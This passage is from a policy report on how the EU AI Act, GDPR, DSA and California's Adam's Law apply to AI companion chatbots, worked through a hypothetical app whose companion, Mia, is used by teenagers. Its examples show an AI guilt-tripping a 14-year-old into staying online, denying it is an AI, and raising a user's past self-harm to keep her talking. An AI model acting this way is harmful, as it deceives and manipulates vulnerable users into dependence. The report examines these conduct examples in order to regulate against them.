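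A federal law modelled on the FRONTIER Act could be stricter than either state's law because it would add audits and a way to halt deployment. A federal law that pre-empted the state laws without imposing comparable duties would leave frontier developers with fewer obligations than they have now.

The maker of the example app has little reason to wait for Congress. The FRONTIER Act's national standard concerns catastrophic risk, and the White House says it wants states to keep protecting children. The Senate draft could reach further, but until its text is public, the maker should expect Adam's Law to apply as planned.

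## Checking a companion chatbot against the EU AI Act

The maker of the example app is the provider of an AI system, so it must follow the AI Act's rules for products. It checks first whether the Act bans the app, then whether the app is high-risk, and finally what it must tell users. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, note that the EU has no legal framework specific to AI companions. The maker therefore has to apply general rules that also cover call-centre bots and coding assistants. The example app's companion is called Mia and communicates only in text.

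### Manipulation and exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5 lists the practices the Act bans. Two of these bans matter most for companion apps, and both have applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide each ban into four conditions. An authority has to establish all four, along with a plausible causal link between the method, the change in behaviour and the harm.

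| Condition | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploiting vulnerabilities, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | The same |
| Method | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
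| Effect on behaviour | The technique aims to distort behaviour materially, or does so in effect. It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide something they otherwise would not have | The exploitation aims to distort behaviour materially, or does so in effect. The authority need not show an impaired ability to decide |
| Harm | The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to the user or others, or is reasonably likely to | The same |

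A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm like the example app's maker, the limit is the lower of the two. Because the fines are so high, the Commission thinks authorities should interpret the bans narrowly.

Suppose a 14-year-old tells Mia at midnight that she is going to bed, and Mia replies that it will be sad and alone without her. Messages like this keep her online most nights. After several months she sleeps badly, has stopped seeing her friends, and becomes anxious whenever she can't open the app.

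Mia's replies could count as a manipulative technique even if nobody at the firm planned them. The European Commission includes systems that learn manipulation from their training data, or from training in which people's ratings steer the model's replies. The firm fine-tuned its model to talk like a friend, and if many of the friends in the sample conversations were clingy, the model may have learned to talk that way too. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. A firm is therefore much safer legally if it looks for such replies before release and trains the model not to give them.

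The user's age makes the case easier to prove because, under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, an authority wouldn't have to show that the girl could no longer make an informed decision. The Commission considers children particularly prone to forming attachments to AI. One of its examples is a human-like system that fosters unhealthy attachment in children by simulating emotions.

The harm must still be significant. The Commission counts psychological harm and recognises that it can build up over time. It considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, and it recommends precaution when children are involved. A single late night would not be significant harm, but months of lost sleep, isolation and anxiety might well be.

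The guidelines describe two companion apps with opposite results. One uses human-like features and emotional cues in a way that makes users dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour, which the Commission gives as an example of psychological harm. The other is also human-like and uses emotional techniques to keep people engaged, but it falls outside the bans because it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The two apps could have the same features, so a developer can't tell from the design alone which one it has built and needs evidence of how the companion behaves and how people respond.

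Adults get less protection. The European Commission does not treat loneliness as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely. A lonely 40-year-old with no other relevant vulnerability could rely only on the manipulation ban. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* objects to such fixed categories because a user can become vulnerable through the relationship itself. Someone who was coping well in January might depend on Mia by June without belonging to any protected group.

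The European consumer organisation BEUC takes a stricter view in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), written with a legal clinic at the university Sciences Po. It argues that companions break the manipulation ban because of how they are designed. The researchers tested three products while posing as vulnerable users. Replika had strong guardrails but fostered dependency, and Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content without protections. Snapchat's My AI restricted some features for young people but still raised concerns. These results could support a case against a particular product, but they don't show that every companion breaks the law, and the Commission's second example suggests that some don't.

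BEUC also fears that the requirement of significant harm will often exclude psychological harm. The Commission's guidelines expressly include it, so proof will be the greater difficulty. A provider isn't responsible for harm from outside causes that it could not reasonably foresee, and a teenager's depression can have many causes. OpenAI already makes a similar argument in the Raine case.

### Sexual content

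The Digital Omnibus added another ban to Article 5, in three provisions that became applicable on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed in May to prohibit companies from releasing a system whose purpose is to generate non-consensual sexual or intimate content or child sexual abuse material. The agreement also prohibits releasing a system without reasonable safety measures to prevent it from generating such content.

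The rule on safety measures is the one an ordinary app maker could break by accident. Missing safeguards are themselves the breach, so an authority doesn't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed or that a user suffered significant harm. The rule is therefore the closest thing in Article 5 to a duty to check a product before release.

The ban is aimed mainly at tools such as "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. An app that produces only text probably wouldn't violate it. The risk would be greater if the firm let Mia send pictures, a common feature of companion apps. A user might upload a classmate's photograph and ask for a nude picture of Mia with that face. Before releasing the feature, the firm would have to test such requests, including reworded ones, and block them. Sexual role-play in text with a 14-year-old fits better under the ban on exploiting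 children's vulnerabilities.

### Features that could make the app high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways an AI system can become high-risk. It can have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or exam marking. Or it can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under other EU safety law.

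Companionship is not on the Annex III list. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) confirm that language-based companions are not specifically high-risk, but warn that one could be if it uses emotion recognition. The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as a face or a voice. If a user types "I can't stop crying" and Mia infers sadness from the words alone, that isn't emotion recognition in the legal sense.

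The app could become high-risk if the firm added voice calls and designed Mia to detect sadness in a user's tone. It would then closely resemble two of the European Commission's high-risk examples, a call-centre system that detects whether customers are angry and a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood. The smartwatch is high-risk even though only the wearer sees its results. Transcribing the user's speech would not count as emotion recognition, and neither would detecting tiredness, which the Act treats as a physical state. Estimating users' ages from their faces would not make the app high-risk either, because the Commission does not consider age a sensitive characteristic for this purpose.

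The draft does not settle the harder case of some newer models, which process sound directly and may respond to a trembling voice even though nobody built a mood detector. Classification depends on the system's intended use, so the firm could argue that it never intended Mia to recognise emotions. That would be hard to argue if it advertised a companion that "hears how you feel".

Advertising matters even more for the second route. A product's intended purpose includes what its provider promises in sales material and instructions. If the firm sells Mia as a friend to talk to, the app is unlikely to be a medical device. If it claims that Mia treats anxiety or detects depression, the EU's Medical Device Regulation may apply. That regulation generally requires an outside assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and this requirement would make the app high-risk under the AI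 Act too.

The maker of a high-risk app would need a risk-management system and would have to consider whether the app was likely to harm people under 18. That assessment would suit a companion aimed at teenagers. It is somewhat odd that a small feature that detects sadness in a user's voice could trigger a full risk assessment when a text companion that stores a child's secrets for years needs none. The duty begins in December 2027 for emotion recognition and in August 2028 for medical products. An outside body may have to assess an emotion-recognition app if the firm doesn't fully apply harmonised standards.

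### Telling users that Mia is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how this requirement applies to AI companions. It applies even if the companion or its underlying model is open source.

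The firm must give the notice by the start of the first conversation. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant" or a technical statement that the system "uses LLMs" (large language models). The example app should display something like "Mia is an AI, not a person", preferably close to the box where users type. Since the app admits 13-year-olds, the wording has to be easy for a child to understand. The firm must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, but these don't replace the notice because users can't see them.

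There is an exception when it is obvious that the other party is an AI. The example app can't safely rely on it, even if the firm argues that anyone who downloads an AI companion knows what it is. The European Commission limits the exception to cases that leave almost no doubt, and rules it out where children or other vulnerable people may use the system and it is less obvious to them that they are interacting with an AI.

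One notice is enough for most chatbots. For companion chatbots, the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary because users may form emotional attachments or dependencies, but it doesn't specify how often to show them. Users could stop noticing reminders that appear too often. A small firm might show one at the start of each day's first conversation and another after a long session, and record why it chose that pattern.

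The system must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks, or when the conversation suggests the user is confused. A companion app can easily fail to do this if the firm instructs the model to stay in character whatever happens. Mia might then answer "Are you real?" with "Of course I am, silly." Before release, the firm should ask the question in many forms, including late in a long conversation and in every language it offers.

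Even a perfect notice may do little to prevent dependence. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions* cites the ELIZA effect, first observed in 1966 and named after an early chatbot, in which people attribute feelings to a program they know is a machine. This is a strong objection to using reminders as the main protection against attachment. The 14-year-old in the example may know that Mia is software and still feel guilty about leaving it alone.

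### Could dependence be a systemic risk?

If the product rules require little assessment, the systemic-risk rules for advanced models might require more. Dependence on a chatbot would count as a systemic risk only if it met all three conditions in Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models.

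The part about impact is the easiest to satisfy. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) reports that more than 100 million Europeans use ChatGPT and that a significant share rely on it for emotional support. If one user in a thousand became harmfully dependent (a hypothetical rate), that would be 100,000 people. Röttger and colleagues reason the same way about bias.

Some causes of user dependence can also come from the model a product is built on. If a laboratory trained its model to please users so thoroughly that it rarely disagreed with them or let a conversation end, every companion app built on that model could start with the same tendency. The app maker adds other causes, such as the persona, the memory and notifications saying that the companion misses the user. Goutbeek finds that whether companions help or harm depends heavily on design choices. This suggests regulating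 the product itself, since companies make many of those choices when they design it.

The main obstacle is the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. People became attached to ELIZA, which had almost no capabilities by today's standards, and the example app runs on a model below the Act's threshold. A laboratory could reasonably argue that dependence comes from human psychology and existed long before advanced models. But the newest models may cause stronger dependence, because they can sustain a convincing relationship for months and adapt to each user's weaknesses. Researchers could test this by giving the same persona and memory to an old, small model and a new, large one. If people became equally dependent on both, the laboratory's argument would be much stronger.

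The Code of Practice doesn't settle whether dependence on a chatbot counts as a systemic risk. Harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four compulsory risks, concerns the "strategic distortion" of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. This fits a covert political campaign much better than a teenager who can't stop chatting, though it could cover a company that used a model to work out which plea would keep each of its millions of users online. Otherwise, dependence would have to fall under the Code's longer list of risks, which includes public health and mentions public mental health. A provider has to consider that list, but it may conclude that dependence doesn't meet the definition.

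The best reading is that dependence on one companion app is not a systemic risk, but that a very widely used advanced model's tendency to foster dependence could be. The Code's mention of mental health would serve little purpose if risks to it could never qualify. A laboratory whose model has tens of millions of users should therefore test for this tendency and, if it decides that the risk isn't systemic, explain why. None of this would directly help the example app's users, because the app's model is below the systemic-risk threshold.

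### What the maker must do before release

The Act requires the firm's app to comply with the bans and properly disclose what it is. It does not require the firm to assess in writing how Mia might affect a 14-year-old, test how Mia responds to a suicidal user, hire an outside evaluator, or send anything to an authority.

In practice, skipping the assessment would be unwise. The European Commission expects providers to take "effective and verifiable" measures against foreseeable manipulation before release, such as safe design, technical safeguards and limits on use. A firm can hardly verify its safeguards without testing them, and it will want dated records if an authority later asks whether it acted responsibly. A short file could cover each condition of the two bans, the conversations the firm tested, the replies it changed, and its reasons for thinking the app isn't high-risk.

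The EU's General Product Safety Regulation may add to the AI Act's requirements. It requires consumer products to be safe in normal and reasonably foreseeable use, and the European Commission says this covers mental health risks from products with AI that isn't high-risk. Manufacturers must carry out an internal risk analysis before selling a product. It is less clear whether a downloadable app counts as a product under the regulation. If it does, the example app's maker already has a general duty to analyse risks, but the regulation has no specific tests for chatbots.

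### Proposals to close the gap

In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent. Under such a rule, the firm would need to verify ages and obtain parental consent for users aged 13 to 15, but it could still offer Mia to a 16-year-old without having assessed its risks.

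The Commission is preparing a broader consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, and scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, promised the proposal before the end of the year (Privacy Laws & Business' *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026* (2026)). Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the law won't bind app makers for some time.

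The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wants the law to cover the many consumer AI products outside the high-risk categories. Goutbeek is more concerned with how companies make money, because advertising gives a chatbot's owner a reason to keep lonely people talking. BEUC wants a ban on features designed to be addictive and on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

A ban on addictive features would help in the case of the 14-year-old, since an authority might no longer have to prove that Mia's midnight pleas had caused her significant harm. But the firm would still decide how to check for such features. BEUC's proposed changes to the AI Act come closer to the missing duty. They would recognise psychological damage from dependence without requiring physical harm, and set stricter compliance requirements for the most immersive companions. Legislators would have to define "immersive"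 carefully, or a firm could avoid those requirements by removing Mia's face and voice while keeping the memory and the pleas to stay.

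## Data-protection and online-platform risk assessments in the EU

The AI Act doesn't require the example app's maker to assess in writing how Mia might affect its users, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) almost certainly requires something close to it. Article 35 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The duty falls on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use the data. The app's maker is the controller of what users tell Mia, even though another company trained the original model.

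The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires providers of very large services, such as ChatGPT, to carry out a different assessment, but the example app's maker does not have to do this one.

### When the GDPR requires an assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR lists three kinds of processing that always need an assessment. The relevant one for companion apps is large-scale use of sensitive data, which includes information about health, religion, sex life and sexual orientation. Users tell Mia about panic attacks and first relationships, and the app stores what they say, even though it never asks for this information. The GDPR gives no figure for "large-scale", but a firm with 800,000 monthly users in the EU would struggle to argue that its processing doesn't qualify. Data protection authorities also look for warning signs such as new technology and vulnerable people, and generally expect an assessment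 when they find at least two.

The assessment has to come before the processing, which may start long before release. If the firm took any of its 2 billion fine-tuning tokens from real people's conversations, it needed to assess that use before training the model.

The company must describe what it will do with the data and why, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out its safeguards. It must seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and, where appropriate, the views of users. It must also review the assessment when the risk changes.

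Most companies keep the finished assessment to themselves, but *Article 36 Prior consultation* (2016) requires a company to consult the regulator before processing the data if the assessment indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller". In practice, authorities expect a consultation when the risk is still high after the planned safeguards, although the literal wording would cover almost every assessment, since Article 35 only applies to high-risk processing. The regulator has eight weeks to respond, plus six more in complex cases, and can pause these deadlines while it waits for information. It can advise changes or ban the processing.

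### A sketch for the example app

The example app's maker would start with what it stores: account details, complete conversations, and the short notes that make up Mia's memory, such as "parents are divorcing" or "stopped eating lunch in March". The app needs the notes to keep up the relationship but hardly needs every message from two years ago, so the firm would delete conversations after 30 days and notes after a year without use.

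The firm also needs a legal basis, one of the GDPR's permitted grounds for using data, and usually explicit consent for the sensitive data. If the firm relies on consent, the GDPR lets children consent to an online service on their own from age 16, but member states may lower this to 13. A 13-year-old may therefore need a parent's permission in one country but not in another.

The risk table might begin like this:

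| Risk | How it could happen | Safeguard | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers learn users' secrets | A hacker copies the stored notes | Encryption, separate storage of names, early deletion | Medium |
| Family members learn them | A parent opens the app on a shared tablet | A PIN, and no message text in notifications | Medium |
| Mia uses a secret to keep someone online | Mia mentions a girl's past self-harm when she tries to leave | A block on raising such notes unprompted, tested before release | Low if the tests succeed |
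| The app stores facts about non-users | A boy describes his friend's abortion | No names of third parties in the notes | Low |

The third risk is emotional as well as a matter of privacy. It belongs in the assessment because Article 35 covers people's rights and freedoms generally, and the harm comes directly from stored data. A firm that checked only security would miss it. The firm may also assess whether Mia gives bad advice to a first-time user, though that question fits less naturally here.

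With these safeguards, the firm could reasonably decide that it need not consult the regulator. If it wanted to keep all conversations indefinitely and let staff read them, it probably should consult. The firm makes that judgment itself, and rating a risk "medium" instead of "high" can let it avoid a consultation that takes up to 14 weeks.

### The Replika decision

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has sanctioned the US company Luka for some of these failures in its companion app, Replika. The app lets users create a virtual friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. On 2 February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka blocked the app there.

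In June the Garante agreed to suspend the order on six conditions, according to its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka had to show Italian users a better privacy policy, add an age gate, stop rejected children from immediately trying another birth date, and make it easy for people to exercise their data rights. It also had to submit plans for keeping under-18s out and for letting users report inappropriate replies.

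In its final decision of April 2025, the Garante assessed the app as it stood on the day of the block. Luka's privacy policy mentioned contracts, consent and other legal authorisation without connecting any of them to a particular use of data. It gave no legal basis for using data to develop the model. Luka produced an impact assessment that discussed legal bases, but it was undated and unsigned, so the Garante held that it couldn't prove Luka had considered the matter before February 2023.

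Luka said Replika was for adults, but it asked new users only for a name, email address and gender, and had no way of blocking someone who said they were a child. The Garante concluded that Luka had not assessed the risks to minors in advance.

Luka's later fixes didn't fully work either, and a developer could find their faults in an afternoon's testing. A child who had signed up with a false birth date could later change it to the real one and keep using the app. Users could avoid the 24-hour wait after a failed age check by using a private browser window and a different email address. The app asked users to confirm their age only if they said outright that they were under 18.

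However, the Garante found that Luka had not breached the rules on children's consent, because Replika was not offered to children. The maker of the example app couldn't use that defence, since it invites 13-year-olds to join.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million and announced a new investigation into how the company had trained its model, according to the regulator's press release *AI*. The regulator asked about Luka's risk assessments during development, among other things. Luka did not answer the formal allegations before the decision, but an appeal is pending.

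A ruling in another case may encourage Luka. OpenAI challenged a fine from the same regulator, the Garante, and on 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole order over jurisdiction without examining the alleged breaches (Tribunale di Roma, 2026; ADVANT Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026). Luka has also disputed the Garante's jurisdiction, saying that it had staff in the Netherlands and that the Dutch regulator should therefore take the lead. But it gave neither a name nor an address for the Dutch business, so its argument looks weak unless it can now produce evidence.

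### What the Digital Services Act requires

The example app would need 56 times as many EU users to reach the DSA's threshold of 45 million a month, about a tenth of the EU's population. It would also have to count as a platform or search engine, which is doubtful for an app that only offers private conversations with a machine.

Under Article 34 of the DSA, the provider of a designated service must assess the systemic risks from the service's design, functioning or use at least once a year. The definition of systemic risk doesn't depend on how capable the service's AI model is. The assessment covers the spread of illegal content and the effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The provider must then adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds, according to Pinsent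 Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. For example, it might redesign a feature, check users' ages or change how its algorithms choose what people see.

The provider must also assess these risks before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them, a term the DSA doesn't define. If OpenAI gave ChatGPT a persona that remembered what teenagers confided and messaged them first, that feature would very likely qualify, at least if the duty covers conversations.

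The provider pays for an independent audit every year. The Commission can also penalise a provider for a poor risk assessment alone. In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The fine came two years after Temu's designation.

### ChatGPT's designation

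In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU (Verfassungsblog, *Searching for Answers*, 2026). The figure had risen to 159.1 million by the time ChatGPT was designated under the DSA on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to count as a search engine under the DSA (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026).

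The European Commission has given OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has since published a newer user count in *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the six months to 30 September 2026, more than four times the threshold for designation. That page doesn't include a risk assessment.

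OpenAI must send its risk assessment to the Commission once the assessment is complete, but it doesn't have to publish it until three months after receiving the auditors' report. If the first audit takes a full year, the public might not see the assessment until spring 2028.

### Does the assessment cover the conversation?

The Commission called ChatGPT "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" because it answers prompts, "including by searching the web". It is unclear whether OpenAI must therefore assess all of ChatGPT or only the search function.

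Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, takes the narrow view that a request for the names of local election candidates should be covered, but a discussion of whom to vote for may not be. Stan also suggests that the Commission avoided the platform label because platform law protects companies from liability for what their users post, and applying it to a chatbot could imply that the model's replies were somebody else's content.

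Vermeulen and Lemoine think Article 34 could also apply to the rest of the product, because it covers a service's "related systems" and the chat function could be one. Even if it isn't, they argue, OpenAI would still have to examine how the model's training and design affect the information it gives people. But they also point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, which suggests that the rules can apply to only part of an app.

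The difference matters most for emotional harm. If a 15-year-old spends an hour telling ChatGPT that she can't cope, then asks for clinics nearby, only the last request needs a web search. On the narrow reading, OpenAI would have to assess whether ChatGPT sends her to a suitable clinic, but not how it replied during the hour before.

The Commission's list of risks includes minors and mental well-being, but every designated service has to assess the same list, so it doesn't establish how much of the chatbot the assessment must cover. The "related systems" argument is stronger, because the same model writes both kinds of reply in the same window, and the earlier conversation can influence what it searches for and how it presents the results. Still, OpenAI reports only its search users, and the Commission relied on that number. Until the Commission or a court decides, OpenAI would be sensible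 to assess the whole conversation.

The DSA could apply differently to similar conversations depending on whether the chatbot is built into a social network. Before the designation, a Commission source told Agence Europe that "the conclusion would have been different" if ChatGPT had been built into social media, as Grok is (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*). The Commission has been investigating Grok and X's recommender systems under the DSA since January 2026.

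### How much one assessment can cover

OpenAI has to comply with the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act's rules for advanced models. Only the GDPR formally requires the example app's maker to do an assessment.

| Question | GDPR | DSA | AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the company assess? | Risks to people from its use of personal data | Systemic risks from a very large service | Large-scale risks from a highly capable model |
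| When? | Before the processing starts | Within four months of designation, then yearly and before critical features | Before release, with later updates |
| Who receives it? | The regulator, if consulted or if it asks | The Commission and auditors, later the public | The AI Office |
| When is the risk too high to go ahead alone? | When it stays high after safeguards, the company must consult | No fixed level; the safeguards must be reasonable, proportionate and effective | When it fails the provider's own criteria, under the Code of Practice |

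A company can use most of the same evidence in these assessments, including the product description, the test results and the record of safeguards, but it has to reach separate conclusions. A single leak of one teenager's private information matters under the GDPR, but it wouldn't be a systemic risk under either of the other laws. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon might pose no particular data protection problem.

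The timing of DSA and GDPR duties can also conflict. PPC Land reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, found one such conflict in 2025. The DSA requires platforms to tell users why they are seeing an advertisement, but by then the company may already have used their data to select it. A company that waited for its yearly DSA assessment to examine a new use of personal data would be too late under the GDPR.

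A company can save work by using one test of its age checks in several risk assessments. Suppose the example app's maker has testers pose as 12-year-olds and try to register 200 times, and 30 attempts succeed. For its GDPR assessment, the firm now knows that it would collect data from children it claims to exclude, much as Luka did. The same result belongs in its AI Act file on exploiting children's vulnerabilities, because the firm can no longer call their presence unforeseeable. If a very large social network later builds Mia into its messaging screen, it can use the figure in its own DSA assessment, provided it keeps the same registration process.

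## Assessing a companion chatbot under US state law

Unlike the AI Act, California's Adam's Law requires a written assessment, before release, of how a companion chatbot might harm a child. The state Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 69 to 4, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, defines a child as anyone under 18. Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027.

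The law also sets time limits, requires operators to switch off memory, and lists fourteen kinds of reply that they must try to prevent. These requirements apply whatever an operator's assessment finds, so the example app's maker has to redesign its companion, Mia, as well as assess it.

### Determining ages or protecting everyone

An operator must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children.

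Apps will mostly determine a user's age by reading a signal from the user's phone. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, operating systems ask for the user's age when somebody sets up an account and pass an age bracket to apps. Eichen and Leong give the brackets as under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. The law treats a developer that receives the signal as knowing the user's age range, so the example app's maker couldn't later claim it thought a 14-year-old was an adult. But the signal depends on the device's settings, so a boy who is given his mother's old phone may appear as an adult to every app on it.

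The operator may receive no signal when someone uses the chatbot in a web browser. It must then have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor", a standard from California's 2024 social media law. The state attorney general has proposed regulations on how to meet that standard, and the final version is due by the end of 2026. Under the proposal, operators could use facial analysis, government identification, or cryptographic checks that reveal only whether the user is a minor. They could not rely on self-declared ages, such as the birth date users type into Replika's age gate.

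An operator can avoid determining ages by treating everyone as a child, but it must then keep the restrictive default settings for each user until it actually knows that the user is an adult. A 40-year-old would have to stop after an hour's conversation, and Mia would retain nothing about her by the next day. An operator that wants to offer adults more than this will have to determine users' ages.

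The duties to assess and audit apply only to an operator that allows child users "once age has been determined", so an operator that never determines anyone's age could argue that it must give children the design protections but does not have to do an assessment. A court might well reject this argument, since it would exempt the operators that know least about their users.

### The four covered harms

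The operator has to evaluate four kinds of harm that a child's use of the chatbot could cause:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child";
- a highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights that state or federal law protects;
- adverse discrimination that violates state or federal law.

Industry groups had asked legislators to tie privacy and discrimination to existing law, and legislators did so. The groups failed to change the definition of psychological harm. A July 2026 committee analysis from the California Legislature summarises their complaint that the standard is "nearly impossible to interpret or implement" because children differ so much in development and resilience. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego also objected, arguing that California should protect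 children from more than just severe harm.

Suppose Mia tells two 14-year-olds that it will be lonely without them. One laughs, but the other stays up until three every night and gives up her friends. The firm could argue that a reasonable child would have laughed. But if the second girl injures herself, the harm is physical and only has to be foreseeable. The definition therefore covers a suicidal teenager more clearly than one who becomes withdrawn and anxious. A sensible assessment would consider vulnerable children for both kinds of harm, because they are the most likely to rely on Mia.

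### What the assessment must contain

The operator must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each covered harm and describe its methods in general terms. It must cite the research and the public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions that anyone can run) it consulted. It must also describe any other evaluations, and any child-safety organisation, expert or researcher it consulted in developing new methods. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify running no other evaluations.

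That last requirement is the most demanding. A public benchmark can't cover Mia's persona or the notes in its memory, so the example app's maker would struggle to explain why it had used only a public benchmark.

Other parts are easier to satisfy. The law doesn't say how many tests an operator must run or how well the chatbot must do on them. The operator doesn't have to consult an expert, publish the assessment or send it to the state. One assessment may cover several comparable chatbots, and the operator may reuse an assessment it made under another law if the scope and effect are substantially similar. The example app's EU data protection assessment would probably not qualify as a whole, but it would supply most of the material on privacy.

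The operator must then adopt and record reasonable safeguards against every child-safety risk "identified in the risk assessment", so this provision does not require it to reduce a risk it never looked for. A state Senate committee had suggested requiring operators to mitigate every reasonably foreseeable risk, whether or not their assessments had identified it.

The operator publishes a separate child safety policy on its website. It describes in general terms how the chatbot prevents covered harms and responds when it detects one, and how the operator checks ages and applies the other protections. The policy doesn't have to include test results.

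The enacted law requires an assessment only before the release of a new or substantially modified chatbot, so a chatbot already on the market may not need one straight away. The version of 17 August would also have required one for existing chatbots by 1 July 2027. The example app's maker has to add parental controls and turn off the chatbot's memory for children by that July, and this redesign probably counts as a substantial modification. The maker could delay the assessment by releasing the new version in June, but it would then learn of any problems with the redesign only after teenagers had begun using it.

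### Limits and forbidden replies

Four default settings apply to children, and only a parent can change them:

- no persistent memory, meaning that the chatbot doesn't use earlier conversations in later ones;
- no push notifications;
- at most one hour in a single session;
- at most two hours a day with all of the operator's companion chatbots.

If no parent has linked an account, the settings stay as they are. The memory rule has an exception for information the chatbot needs to keep the child safe. The rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can return to saved conversations as long as the operator doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. The law seems to let operators turn memory on by default for this age group if effective controls stop memory from weakening the other safeguards. For example, a control could keep Mia from bringing up a user's past self-harm.

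The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of reply to a child. These include encouraging self-harm and engaging in obscene conversation. Others concern the child's relationship with the chatbot, which must not claim to be human or capable of emotion, express romantic interest, discourage breaks, encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, or ask for gifts to keep the relationship going.

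Mia's midnight plea that it will be sad and alone breaks at least two of these rules. A California prosecutor would only have to show that the firm hadn't taken reasonable measures to prevent such pleas, whereas an EU authority would have to prove that they had caused significant harm or were reasonably likely to. The rule on emotional support is harder to follow, because the firm trained Mia to talk like a friend and many users will want that. Mia can presumably still listen to a girl who has had a bad day, but shouldn't tell her to come back whenever she feels low.

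The operator needs a documented crisis protocol that refers children to a suicide hotline or crisis text line. If it determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent with a linked account, easily connect the child to the US crisis line 988 or an equivalent, or do both. It cannot notify the parent if that could put the child in serious danger. By 2028 the operator must also have tested with children and parents whether they can find and use the safety features, and it must repeat the test every two years.

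### An outline for the example app

The maker might begin its assessment by listing the exact version of the app, the number of users in each age bracket, and the settings it tested, although Adam's Law doesn't require any of these. It should test Mia with memory on and off, because some parents will turn memory on.

| Covered harm | What could happen | Evidence | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Mia agrees with a suicidal 15-year-old that nobody would miss him | Short and long test conversations, with clinicians rating the replies | Further training, a crisis filter, a direct link to 988 |
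| Financial | Mia asks a girl to buy it a virtual present to prove she cares | A search of all test conversations for requests to spend money | A block on such requests and a monthly spending limit |
| Psychological or emotional | Mia makes a boy feel guilty for leaving, and he stops seeing his friends | Mia's replies when testers try to end a conversation | Training on neutral goodbyes |
| Privacy | Mia mentions a user's pregnancy while her brother is using the app | Parts of the GDPR assessment, and tests on shared devices | A PIN, and a block on raising sensitive notes unprompted |
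| Discrimination | Mia gives a gay teenager worse advice about bullying | Identical messages in which only the user's identity changes | Retraining and a repeat of the test |

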